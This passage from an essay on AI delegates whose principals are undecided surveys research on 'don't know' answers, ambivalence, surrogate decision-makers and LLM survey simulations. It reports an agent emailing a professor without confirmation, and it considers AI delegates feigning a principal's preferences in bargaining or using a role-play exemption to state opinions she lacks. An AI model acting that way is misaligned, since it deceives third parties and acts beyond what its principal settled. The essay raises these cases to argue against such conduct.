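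Smith ran a similar check on the power and housing question alone. Its average association with four other domestic questions was about 0.43 among consistent respondents and only about 0.1 among switchers. So Converse's model nearly fits the question he thought it fitted best, but is an exaggeration for the others.

If the trouble is noise in the questions, asking more of them should help, because random errors cancel out. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k similar questions, each with reliability r, is

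kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.4, averaging five questions gives 0.77 and averaging ten gives 0.87. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many real survey questions on one broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became steadily more stable as the number of questions rose, and could be almost as stable as party identification. *Static stability and evolving constraint* also reports surprisingly stable preferences in panels from the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s.

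That is encouraging for delegates, but the finding covers only a person's leaning across a whole area of policy. Freeder and colleagues (2018), describing this work, limit the claim to "broad 'issue domains'". Ten questions about housing might show that Joan has favoured more building for years, even if she has never thought about whether it should include four-storey blocks in her own street. A delegate with those ten answers could say with some confidence that she usually supports new housing, but saying that she supports this rule would go beyond its evidence.

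John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third account in *A simple theory of survey response* (1992). They argued that most people have a stock of "considerations", or reasons for and against something, rather than a fixed answer or no views at all. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind.

Say that Joan has ten considerations about the zoning rule, six in favour and four against. When someone asks her, three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will say yes two times out of three. If a pollster asks her twice, some months apart, she will give the same answer both times in only 56% of cases, which is barely better than a coin. Her neighbour, with nine considerations in favour and one against, will say yes every time, because at most one of the three can be against. (In real life the three aren't random. Recent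 news makes some thoughts easier to recall, and so does the question that came just before.)

Judged only by her past yes and no answers, this Joan would look much like someone with no opinion. A transcript of her talking about housing would show ten real thoughts and a mild lean towards yes, which is a reason to build a delegate from an interview and not only from old survey forms. Reporting that "she leans towards the rule and has serious reservations" would also be more accurate than reporting either yes or no.

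Averaging Joan's answers can't decide between this account and the measurement-error one. Her balance of six reasons to four is stable, so on either account the average of enough answers would show a steady, mild opinion in favour. The accounts differ over whether the variation in her answers is error or part of what she thinks. If it is error, a delegate should ask more questions and report the average, but if it is part of what she thinks, the average leaves out her four reasons against, which may be what the city most needs to hear.

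Berinsky, in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, complains that Zaller and Feldman pay too little attention to the interview as a conversation between two people. Someone whose view is unpopular may adjust it to suit the listener. Smith describes "don't know" as a compromise for such people, less embarrassing than the truth and less dishonest than claiming the opposite view. The Joan who keeps quiet to stay on good terms with her neighbours is one of them, and a delegate would learn more from her "don't know" about the neighbours than about her view of the zoning rule.

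### What a "don't know" box does to the answers

How often people say "don't know" depends heavily on whether the question includes it as an option. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4% when it did. Schuman and Presser found the same effect across many questions, with typical increases of 20 to 25 percentage points.

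Smith lists other things that go with high rates of "don't know", including telephone interviews, poor rapport, interviewers who don't probe for an answer, questions with only two possible answers, and questions that call for a lot of thought.

When a survey asks about invented laws, offering a "don't know" box mostly lets people admit the truth, and false opinions drop by about two-thirds. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) argue that on ordinary questions the box instead encourages people to "satisfice", meaning to settle for an answer that is just good enough to get past the question. In their data, the people most drawn to it had the least education or put the least effort into the interview. It was also more popular late in the survey and among people who answered in secret instead of aloud. Leaving it out did not reduce the quality of the answers, which the researchers judged partly by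 how consistent people were over time. On this view, many people who tick "don't know" have an opinion that they could have reported with a little more work.

The same person may tick "don't know" on abortion because she is tired and wants to save effort, and on the Monetary Control Act because she has never heard of it. Consistency over time is also an imperfect test of whether an opinion is real. Someone who thinks "monetary control" means lower prices can make the same mistake two years in a row, and Smith expected such guesses to be somewhat consistent.

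The setting may also matter. Krosnick and colleagues used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Their conclusion had become conventional wisdom, but *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that it should be reassessed.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people in 30 countries. The average person gave a usable answer to 45.4 of 47 questions about values and opinions, so only about 3% of answers were missing. The two questions with the most missing answers asked people to place themselves between left and right (14.9%) and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). Every other question was below 10%. These figures don't separate people who didn't know from people who refused to say, and with a question about sexual harassment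 the difference could be large.

A delegate therefore has no natural rate of "don't know" to copy. A delegate tuned to match the European survey would leave roughly one question in thirty blank, while one tuned to the version of the American question that offered "don't know" would do so more than one time in five. The same problem affects comparisons between real respondents and simulated ones, which seldom answer "don't know", because the size of the gap depends partly on the human survey used.

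A delegate that finds an old "don't know" in Joan's records also has to work out what she meant by it. *Scale sensitive response behavior* repeats a list of five explanations other than ignorance: mixed feelings when the scale has no middle, neutral feelings when it has no neutral answer, a question that the person can't understand, confusion about what the points on the scale mean, and satisficing. How often mixed feelings are the explanation varies a great deal between studies. These are the shares of non-answers that Smith collected:

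| Study | Share that was ambivalent |
|---|---|
| US election survey, 1956 (15 questions) | 34% |
| US election survey, 1960 (8 questions) | 41% |
| Faulkenberry and Mason's wind energy survey | 45% |
| Members of nine trade unions | about 50% |
| Women in Taiwan, on abortion | 76% |
| American college students | 80% |

The two election surveys let people answer "not sure, it depends" or say they had no opinion. In the Taiwanese study, the researchers inferred ambivalence from each woman's answers to related questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but even the lowest is a third. The people who said "it depends" also differed from those with no opinion. On the power and housing question in 1958, 29% of those who said "it depends" were very interested in politics and 23% had been to college. Among people with no opinion, the figures were 16% and 4%.

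So a delegate that assumes Joan had nothing to say whenever she answered "don't know" will often be wrong, and it will make this mistake most often with people who have thought hard about the matter.

### Measuring mixed feelings

Joan would mark the middle of an ordinary rating scale whether she was torn about the rule or indifferent to it, because the scale records only the good she sees in the rule minus the bad. Sturgis and Smith suspect that some people also choose the middle to avoid admitting that they have no idea what the question is about.

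Separate questions about the good side and the bad side give two ratings, P and N, each on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). A common way to combine them is a formula named after the psychologist Dale Griffin:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part of the formula is the average strength of the two reactions. The second part is the gap between them, which the formula subtracts because someone whose feelings all point one way isn't ambivalent. The score is high only when the two ratings are both strong and similar.

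| Joan's ratings (P, N) | Net opinion, P − N | Average strength | Gap | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4): loves it and hates it | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1): sees nothing in it either way | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 1): plainly in favour | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| (4, 2): in favour, with a reservation | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first two Joans have the same net opinion, but the formula gives them ambivalence scores three points apart. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which gives a Joan who strongly favours the rule but has one modest reservation the same score as the Joan who sees nothing good or bad in it. A delegate would confuse these two if it stored only the ambivalence score, and would confuse the first two if it stored only the net opinion. Keeping both of Joan's ratings avoids these mistakes and takes almost no extra effort.

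Griffin's formula calculates Joan's ambivalence from her two ratings, without anyone asking her whether she feels torn. Researchers therefore distinguish this calculated ambivalence from the ambivalence a person feels, which they measure by asking whether she has mixed feelings or feels pulled in two directions. Miller and Peterson (2004) describe a similar divide among measures of how strong an attitude is. "Operative" measures come from the attitude itself or the way a person forms it, and "meta-attitudinal" ones come from what people believe about their own attitudes.

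The two kinds can disagree. Joan might rate the rule (4, 4), which gives her the formula's highest possible score, but deny being torn because she thinks about her daughter's rent at work and her garden at weekends, and seldom about both at once. Or she might rate it (4, 1), which gives her the lowest possible score, but feel awful and say she is torn because her husband is against the rule.

A delegate that has interviewed Joan about housing can estimate P and N from what she said, so it has grounds to report that she sees strong reasons on both sides. It has grounds to report that she feels torn only if she said so. The difference matters when the delegate decides whether to ask her again. If Joan has never compared her two strong reactions, she may find the choice much harder once somebody asks her to, and her answer then may be the first that takes both into account.

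## Ethical arguments, and evidence from people who decide for others

Suppose Joan's delegate has interviewed her about housing and has good reason to think she is torn over the zoning rule. It could tell the city so, or answer "yes" or "no" for her anyway. The choice is ethical, but the arguments rest partly on facts about people, such as whether they want someone else to decide for them and how well anyone else can. Most of the older evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak. Researchers have recently begun to study people who hand decisions to AI.

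### The case for passing the doubt on

A delegate gets its authority from its principal. In American law, roughly, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. If the principal is undecided, nothing she has said or done favours "yes" over "no", so her delegate has no authority to give either answer as hers.

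But Joan might have told the delegate to fill in the form however it liked. That would permit it to tick a box, but it wouldn't make "Joan supports the rule" true, because agreeing to a false description of herself doesn't make it accurate. So "you decide" is enough for a delegate to choose between the two building schemes for her plot, but not to tell a pollster what she thinks.

The people who receive the answer have a stake too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe someone who values a forest but is short of time, and who asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment gets the person's position wrong, they have acted against their own values. The official who reads the comment is also worse off, and would be even if the sender had no position at all. A planner who believes that Joan supports the zoning rule may spend no time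 on her worries about the garden, and a neighbour may count on her at the public hearing. (When thousands of delegates do the same, the totals go wrong as well, which is a separate problem for votes and consultations.)

Many third parties don't need to know what the principal thinks. A waiter who takes a booking for a window table learns where Joan will sit, and whether she likes windows doesn't matter to him. The argument that a delegate's answer could mislead people applies when the listener will treat it as evidence of what she thinks.

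Reporting Joan's doubt also leaves her free to decide later. If the city has recorded a "yes" from her, she has to contradict her own record to say "no", and perhaps explain herself to people who relied on it. If the delegate also stores "Joan supported the zoning rule" in its memory, it may treat its own guess as evidence the next time somebody asks about housing, and become more confident without learning anything new about her.

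This last argument weakens when waiting harms the principal. If Joan's delegate reports that she is undecided between the building schemes, and she hasn't chosen by the end of Friday, the city applies its default and she loses the choice that the report was supposed to protect.

### People who would rather not decide

Many people delegate because they don't want to make up their minds, and an assistant that always reported back that they were unsure would serve them poorly. One participant in an experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026) wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

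In the experiment, 243 people played an online trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and had a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing swaps. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move the player could change. A "coach" commented on a move the player had drafted. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

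When the researchers asked participants which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none. Yet the delegate may have been the most useful of the three. Earlier groups without AI had averaged 0.537 on a scale where 1 is the best result a group could reach, and groups with access to the delegate scored 0.084 higher. That gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), so it is suggestive at best.

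Most players, then, liked advice but wanted to make the final decision, while a sizeable minority were happy to give that up. The game can't show what undecided people want, though. The experimenters assigned the value of every chip, so players always knew what they were after, even when they were unsure which swap to propose. Turns also lasted only 60 seconds, and the model used about ten of them, so players had little time to weigh its advice.

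Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. Among other things, they searched for users who let the AI judge right and wrong for them. Severe cases, such as a user who trusts only the AI's ethical guidance, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk that the user would adopt false beliefs or hand over value judgements or personal decisions.

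When users did hand over value judgements, they nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or that people may have a robust desire to defer.

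Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to return to the same chat and say so. The researchers found no clear case of a user later rejecting a value judgement borrowed from the AI, but their method would miss most such cases.

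It is hard to tell from transcripts how many of these users were in doubt. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may have no view, or may have a firm one and want reassurance. The researchers' definition of harm also doesn't fit undecided users well. They count a value judgement as harmful to the user when it isn't authentic to her values, which assumes that her values already point one way. If Joan's don't, she has no view of the zoning rule for an AI's verdict to contradict, and she can easily adopt the verdict as her own.

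In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied regret more directly. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student a draft. On average, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Trust was 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the other tasks. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Trust was highest (3.95) when the agent compared three internship offers and recommended one. That task called for more personal judgement,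 but students trusted the agent more because they could ignore its recommendation.

One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still wanted a check because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had authorised sending the email without settling what it should say, and might have discovered a preference on seeing the draft. The researchers didn't measure doubt, and this comment is the closest the study comes to evidence about it. The sample was small and technically minded. Unlike with the other tasks, nobody could take the email back, and another person, a professor, saw it. Pochampally and colleagues accept that they can't say which of these differences mattered most.

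None of this is much of an objection to reporting doubt, since Joan doesn't have to do anything when the delegate tells the city "she hasn't decided". Being asked tires people, so their wish for relief is a reason not to refer questions back too often. If Joan also wants relief from a choice, the delegate can make it for her, favouring an option she can undo, and tell her what it chose. The email study suggests stopping before a step that other people will see and that can't be reversed, even if she has already said "go ahead".

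### An agent who knows more

Joan may be undecided only because she doesn't know whether the rule would lower rents. A delegate could read the research on zoning in a minute and might then know better than she does which answer is better for her. Politicians have long used this argument to justify acting on their own judgment instead of their constituents' views.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for representatives using their own judgement in 1774, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to the British parliament. He said that a representative owes his constituents his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and one who follows his constituents' instructions a delegate. An AI delegate could behave as either. The difference matters when a principal, such as Joan, is undecided and has given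 no instructions. A representative who only follows instructions can then only ask her or stay silent, while a trustee can act on his own judgement.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". She argued that a person doesn't represent others if he ignores what they want and does what he thinks best for them, like a guardian, or if he only carries out their orders, like a tool. On her view, a representative may sometimes act against people's wishes, but needs a good reason based on their interests.

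Pitkin also observed that writers on this subject disagree partly because they understand interests differently. If what is good for people is like a scientific question, it makes sense to leave it to whoever knows most, but if it is like a taste, the representative should ask, because nobody can settle it for anyone else. She placed most political questions somewhere in between.

That distinction is a good guide to Joan's different kinds of doubt. If she cares only about rents, the rule's effect on them is a factual question, which the delegate can resolve because it knows more. If she can't decide how much her garden matters compared with her daughter's rent, reading more research won't help, and a delegate that settles it is supplying its own taste.

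Even in the favourable case, the delegate does better to show its reasoning than to answer only "yes". It could say, "Joan wants lower rents and hasn't studied the rule. The evidence suggests the rule would lower them, so she would probably support it." The city can then see which part comes from Joan and which from the delegate, and Joan can object if she sees that the delegate forgot her garden.

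Burke's constituents were also protected by their power to vote him out. He took positions on Irish trade and on relief for Catholics that many in Bristol disliked, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest there when it was clear he would lose. Joan can dismiss her delegate too, but only if she finds out what it said for her. A trustee that answers hundreds of small questions a week in her name is much harder to monitor than a member of parliament.

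### How well relatives decide for patients

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors usually ask a surrogate, either someone she named in advance or her next of kin. The surrogate is supposed to use "substituted judgement", making the decision the patient would have made if she were able. If nobody can tell what she would have decided, the usual fallback is her best interests.

Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them, or if the two had already talked about the patient's wishes.

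It is tempting to read this as showing that relatives misjudge a third of patients' wishes, but that assumes that all the patients had wishes to misjudge. Suppose that a share d of the patients' answers are coin flips, and that surrogates predict the rest with accuracy a. Surrogates will match half of the coin flips by luck, so

0.68 = (1 − d) × a + d/2.

If every patient had a settled view, the surrogates' accuracy in predicting settled views was 68%. If 30% of the patients' answers were coin flips, that accuracy rises to 76%, and if 64% were, it rises to 100%. A 64% share of coin flips is far-fetched, but researchers can't rule it out from the overall accuracy rate alone. To learn how often surrogates misread a settled view, researchers would have to find out which patients had one, for instance by asking patients again later.

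The review does undermine confidence in resolving doubt by guesswork. People who had known the patient for years, and in many cases had discussed the subject, still failed to match about one answer in three. Whether they misread the patient's views or invented them, it would have been more accurate to say "this is my best guess" than "this is what she wants".

Patients don't all want their surrogates to be strict about their wishes, either. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How strictly do dialysis patients want their advance directives followed?*, asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. The replies were strikingly spread out:

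| Leeway to override the patient's stated wish | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No single default would suit everyone in this group. A surrogate who always followed the stated wish would disappoint the 31% who gave complete leeway, and one who always followed best interests would disappoint the 39% who gave none. Some of those who gave complete leeway may have been unsure of their first answer, while others may have been sure of it but trusted their family more. The question about leeway doesn't separate these motives, but a surrogate can follow the answer in either case. An AI delegate could ask the same question, and Joan may well know how much freedom she wants to give it even if she has no idea what to think about zoning.

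A person might give her daughter more freedom to decide for her than she gives software. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted their family in future discussions about end-of-life care, and 36% wanted their doctors there. Patients were most comfortable with laws that gave their family authority to decide if they no longer could. Relatives are only moderately good at predicting patients' choices, so accuracy is unlikely to be the whole reason for this preference. People may want decisions made by those who will live with them, and they wouldn't automatically place the same trust in a more accurate AI.

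### An AI surrogate for resuscitation

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built an AI agent to act as a medical surrogate. Fifteen people in Singapore aged 40 or over told a system based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what mattered to them in daily life and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each one, they chose whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation, and then saw the agent's recommendation. The system passed their answers and comments from each round into the next.

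Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%). In 9 of those 65 cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, yet they said its decision matched what they wanted. The agent's recommendation therefore matched the person's own choice in only 56 cases (75%). Even that figure may overstate how well the agent predicted choices. Based on the choices that Sim and colleagues list, repeating each person's previous answer would have matched their choice in 43 of the 60 cases after the first round, compared with 44 for the agent.

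The nine reversals are the most interesting result for a delegate. Perhaps those people had been close to undecided and the agent's reasons helped them see what they wanted. One participant said that the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. Perhaps the agent persuaded them, or they were being polite. Nobody asked them again a week later, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction would matter if the agent were speaking to a doctor, because it could be creating the patient's view instead of reporting it.

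The system couldn't report doubt because its instructions required a yes or no in every case, and participants noticed this. One said he found the choice difficult because he had been thinking "yes, maybe with some condition" and also no with some condition. Another wanted percentages, such as 60% yes and 40% no. A condition such as "yes, unless I would never leave intensive care" would have given a doctor something to act on. Percentages are more ambiguous, because a doctor couldn't tell whether 60% described how strongly the patient leaned towards yes or how sure the agent was about her.

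Several participants asked for facts instead of a decision. One woman, who found it hard to imagine how much she would suffer, wanted the agent to describe the symptoms and the chances "so I can decide". She would have accepted an agent that knew more than she did, but only as a source of information. Another participant complained that the agent was too agreeable and did not help him break down the scenarios. These were early reactions from 15 well-educated volunteers to imagined emergencies, so they are better evidence of what such an agent should be able to express than of how many patients are in doubt.

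### Silence and pretence in bargaining

Being honest about a principal's indifference can cost the principal money. Suppose Joan is selling her car and doesn't mind whether the buyer collects it this week or next month. The buyer needs it this week and would pay up to $300 extra for that. If Joan's delegate says she doesn't mind, the buyer collects the car this week and pays nothing extra.

The delegate can avoid that without lying. It can keep Joan's indifference to itself and offer collection this week for another $100, which leaves Joan $100 better off and the buyer $200 better off than if he had to wait. Or it can falsely claim that Joan badly needs the car until next month, hoping to get the full $300. This can backfire, because a buyer who believes it may agree to wait and ask for $100 off in return. Joan is then $100 worse off than if her delegate had been candid, and the buyer is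 $200 worse off.

Human negotiators have some licence to feign preferences. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but the official commentary says that claims about what settlement a client would accept don't ordinarily count. Experienced negotiators know to discount such claims, but members of the public may not discount an AI delegate's claims about its principal. If a delegate were known to feign preferences, people would soon stop believing it about the real ones.

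If the delegate talks freely about the things Joan cares about and goes quiet on the rest, its silence reveals what she doesn't care about. To avoid this, it has to routinely decline questions about her priorities. Even then, the other side will learn something about her position from how the delegate bargains. Zhu and colleagues note that in their trading game, every offer and refusal reveals something about what a player values.

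An undecided principal creates a different problem because the delegate doesn't know what to ask for. In Joan's job offers, for example, a point of interesting work seems worth anywhere from $2,000 to $5,000 a year to her. If employer A wants to make the job one point duller and increase the salary, the delegate can safely accept a raise of $5,000 or more and refuse one of less than $2,000. Joan can't yet rank the trades in between, so the delegate should ask her about those. It can do all this without telling the employer that she is undecided or pretending that she has a fixed price.

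So the bargaining objection is a good reason for the delegate not to volunteer every doubt to the other side. It doesn't justify inventing a preference, and it doesn't apply to what the delegate tells Joan, who needs to know that it held out for $100 over something she had said she didn't care about.

### Doubt that comes and goes with the question

Far more people say "don't know" when a questionnaire offers it as an option. A sceptic could conclude from this that the questionnaire itself creates much of the doubt, and that a delegate has no duty to preserve doubt that is barely real.

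But wording also changes the other answers. Joan might support "limiting local rules so that more homes are built" and oppose "taking control of building away from neighbourhoods". If her doubt is unreal because it depends on the phrasing, her "yes" is unreal for the same reason. The objection removes one reason to report "undecided", but the delegate still has no better reason to report anything else.

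Unlike a single questionnaire, a delegate can check several wordings against what Joan has told it, or ask her two versions in the interview. If she is torn under every version, her doubt doesn't come from the wording. If she answers "yes" to one version and "no" to the other, the most informative report gives both answers with their wordings. An official would then learn that Joan wants more homes and also wants a say, which he couldn't learn from either answer alone.

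### What developers tell their models

The companies that build the models behind most delegates publish rules for how those models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, grouping them under five values that include "faithfulness to human intent". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

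Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises some of these values. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's preferences.

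The honesty rule would require Joan's delegate to admit its own uncertainty about what she thinks. The guidance on context encourages it to work out her preferences from the record, which is useful if she has any. As described, neither covers a record that shows she has none. The rule on agency comes closest because it gives the delegate a reason to send the zoning question back to Joan so that she can choose for herself, but it doesn't settle what the delegate should tell the city in the meantime.

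The older version was no more explicit. OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more detailed rules on honesty. Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even to be kind, and it shouldn't create false impressions with technically true statements. It may decline to share information. In the car sale, these rules would allow Claude to keep quiet about Joan's indifference but not to invent a need for the car.

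The constitution tells Claude to look for the goals behind a user's request and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. It also says that waiting for a human can hold up a long task, so Claude should look for ways round the delay, such as asking someone a question while it carries on with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. This is sensible advice for a delegate with an undecided principal, but it is given for long tasks in general, and the constitution has no specific rule for reporting that a user hasn't made up her mind.

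The gap appears with digital twins. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not, for example, persuasive writing or role-play that a user has set up. If Claude tells the city in its own voice that "Joan supports the rule", that is a sincere assertion, and it is false if she is undecided. If Claude is playing Joan and answers "I support the rule", that is role-play of a kind, but the official reading the reply doesn't know this and takes it as Joan's opinion. The role-play exemption seems to permit this answer, even though the reasons for the honesty rules apply in full.

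Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. Anthropic's model followed its developer's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, each judged by a model from its own company. The models and rules are out of date, but one problem would affect any such test. An OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm was to give a disclaimer and generic safety advice, so the AI judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. A rule that was only "express uncertainty" could cause a similar mistake. A delegate that knows Joan is torn would pass if it told the city "I'm not sure what she thinks", even though it does know and hasn't reported that she is torn.

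## Comparison studies: do simulated people doubt as real people do?

A delegate can follow every rule about honesty and still misrepresent Joan if it can't tell which questions she would be unsure about. The closest evidence comes from studies that simulate real survey respondents with a language model and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Simulated people generally differ less from one another than real people do, and their opinions are more consistent. Few of the studies examine doubt directly, and some remove it from the data before making the comparison.

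### How the studies work

Researchers give a model a persona, which is a description of one person, and tell it to answer survey questions as that person would. The persona may contain a few facts, such as age, education and party, or hundreds of the person's earlier answers. The researchers then compare the simulated answers with the real ones, either person by person or across the whole group. A model can match the group's results well but individual answers badly if its mistakes cancel out.

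In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real answers person by person, using a long-running Dutch survey panel. They built personas from what people had said before 2023 and used them to predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regularly repeated questionnaires, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers when given no information about the person and 51% when given the person's background. Adding a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers raised the figure to 53%.

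The personas did best on questions that most people answered alike and worst on questions where answers varied. Varied answers don't necessarily indicate doubt, since a question can divide a public in which everyone is certain. But a delegate can get a good match rate from easy questions, and that rate is then little evidence of how it would handle a question on which Joan wavers.

### How "don't know" disappears

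Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared three models with 5,441 respondents to a 2020 American election survey. They first removed "non-substantive codes", which normally include refusals and "don't know", from the human data. This excluded between 0.3% and 13.7% of respondents, depending on the question. The models could not give such answers either. On government help with health insurance, for example, they could choose only an increase, a decrease or no change.

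Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on one real person in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 questions. The prompt told the model to "select exactly one" of the listed answers, which didn't include "don't know". The two models they tested gave only 19 unusable answers out of 420,000. By contrast, an analysis that needed all 15 answers from everyone had to drop 1,558 of the 14,000 respondents (11%), nearly all because the real person's answers were incomplete.

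The personas did include some doubt, because Suchecki and Florès kept any "don't know" answers a person had given about her values or circumstances. Her description could therefore show that she was unsure about one thing, but the model couldn't reply that she was unsure about another.

A good score in a study that leaves out "don't know" is not evidence that a delegate would recognise an undecided principal. Neither of these studies set out to measure doubt, and leaving it out is reasonable for a researcher who wants to compare the opinions of people who have them.

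### When the model could have said "don't know"

The zoning question that Joan's city asks comes from a study that did offer the option. Morris ran the study for Verasight, an American survey company that had asked 1,500 adults the question in June 2025. The model received each person's age, sex, race, education, income, location and politics, along with the same three answer choices.

| | People | Simulated people |
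|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know/not sure | 29% | 0% |

None of the simulated people were unsure, and the model put the wrong side ahead. If Morris had dropped the undecided people from the human data, the real result would have been 39% to 61%. The comparison would still have shown that the model had the wrong side ahead, but a better model that produced a 39% to 61% split would have appeared to match the public perfectly, even though it assigned a view to the 29% who were undecided.

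The prompt may partly explain the zero, because it called for the "most likely" answer for each persona. Suppose that among people with Joan's profile 45% would keep the rules, 30% would limit them and 25% don't know. The most likely answer for each of them is "keep", so even a model with exactly the right percentages would never answer "don't know". The prompt doesn't explain the model's other mistake, which was usually choosing "limit" when "keep" was the most popular answer.

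Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents are a poor substitute. But it published its prompt and figures, so others can repeat the test. The result also comes from one question and an old model, GPT-4o-mini, although Morris found that this model did better than the newer OpenAI models he tried.

More information about each person didn't reliably help. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) switched to GPT-5 and added each person's voting record and opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs. Adding the tariff opinion improved the match with individuals but in some cases made the totals less accurate. They suspect, but didn't test, that the model put undecided people on the wrong side. On immigration, the version with the most information missed by 11.3 percentage points, and the prompt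 didn't offer "don't know" as an answer.

In a later study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. They told it to give "don't know" 2–5% on familiar questions such as presidential approval and 18–35% on obscure policies, and that young people, people with less education and people who don't follow the news say it more often. Any realistic rate of doubt in the results would therefore be due in large part to the prompt. Across 16 questions, the simulated percentages were off by 6.6 points on average, ranging from 1.8 points on voting for Congress to 12.8 on how much people had heard about an American strike in Venezuela.

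Someone could give a delegate the same kind of instruction, but would first have to judge how familiar the public is with each new question. Even a correct judgement would give only the share of people who are unsure. If 29% of people are unsure about zoning, we still don't know whether Joan is one of them. Morris and colleagues suggest a separate stage to predict which people have no real opinion, but they haven't built one.

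### Opinions that fit together too well

A delegate that can't report doubt has to fill the gap with something, and Joan's party is an obvious candidate. How badly this goes wrong depends on how closely people's opinions follow their politics. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated and real people on three American surveys:

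- 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most of them answered again ten days later.
- 856 people in the 2024 General Social Survey answered 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, crime, abortion and free speech.
- 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, and most took part in a follow-up.

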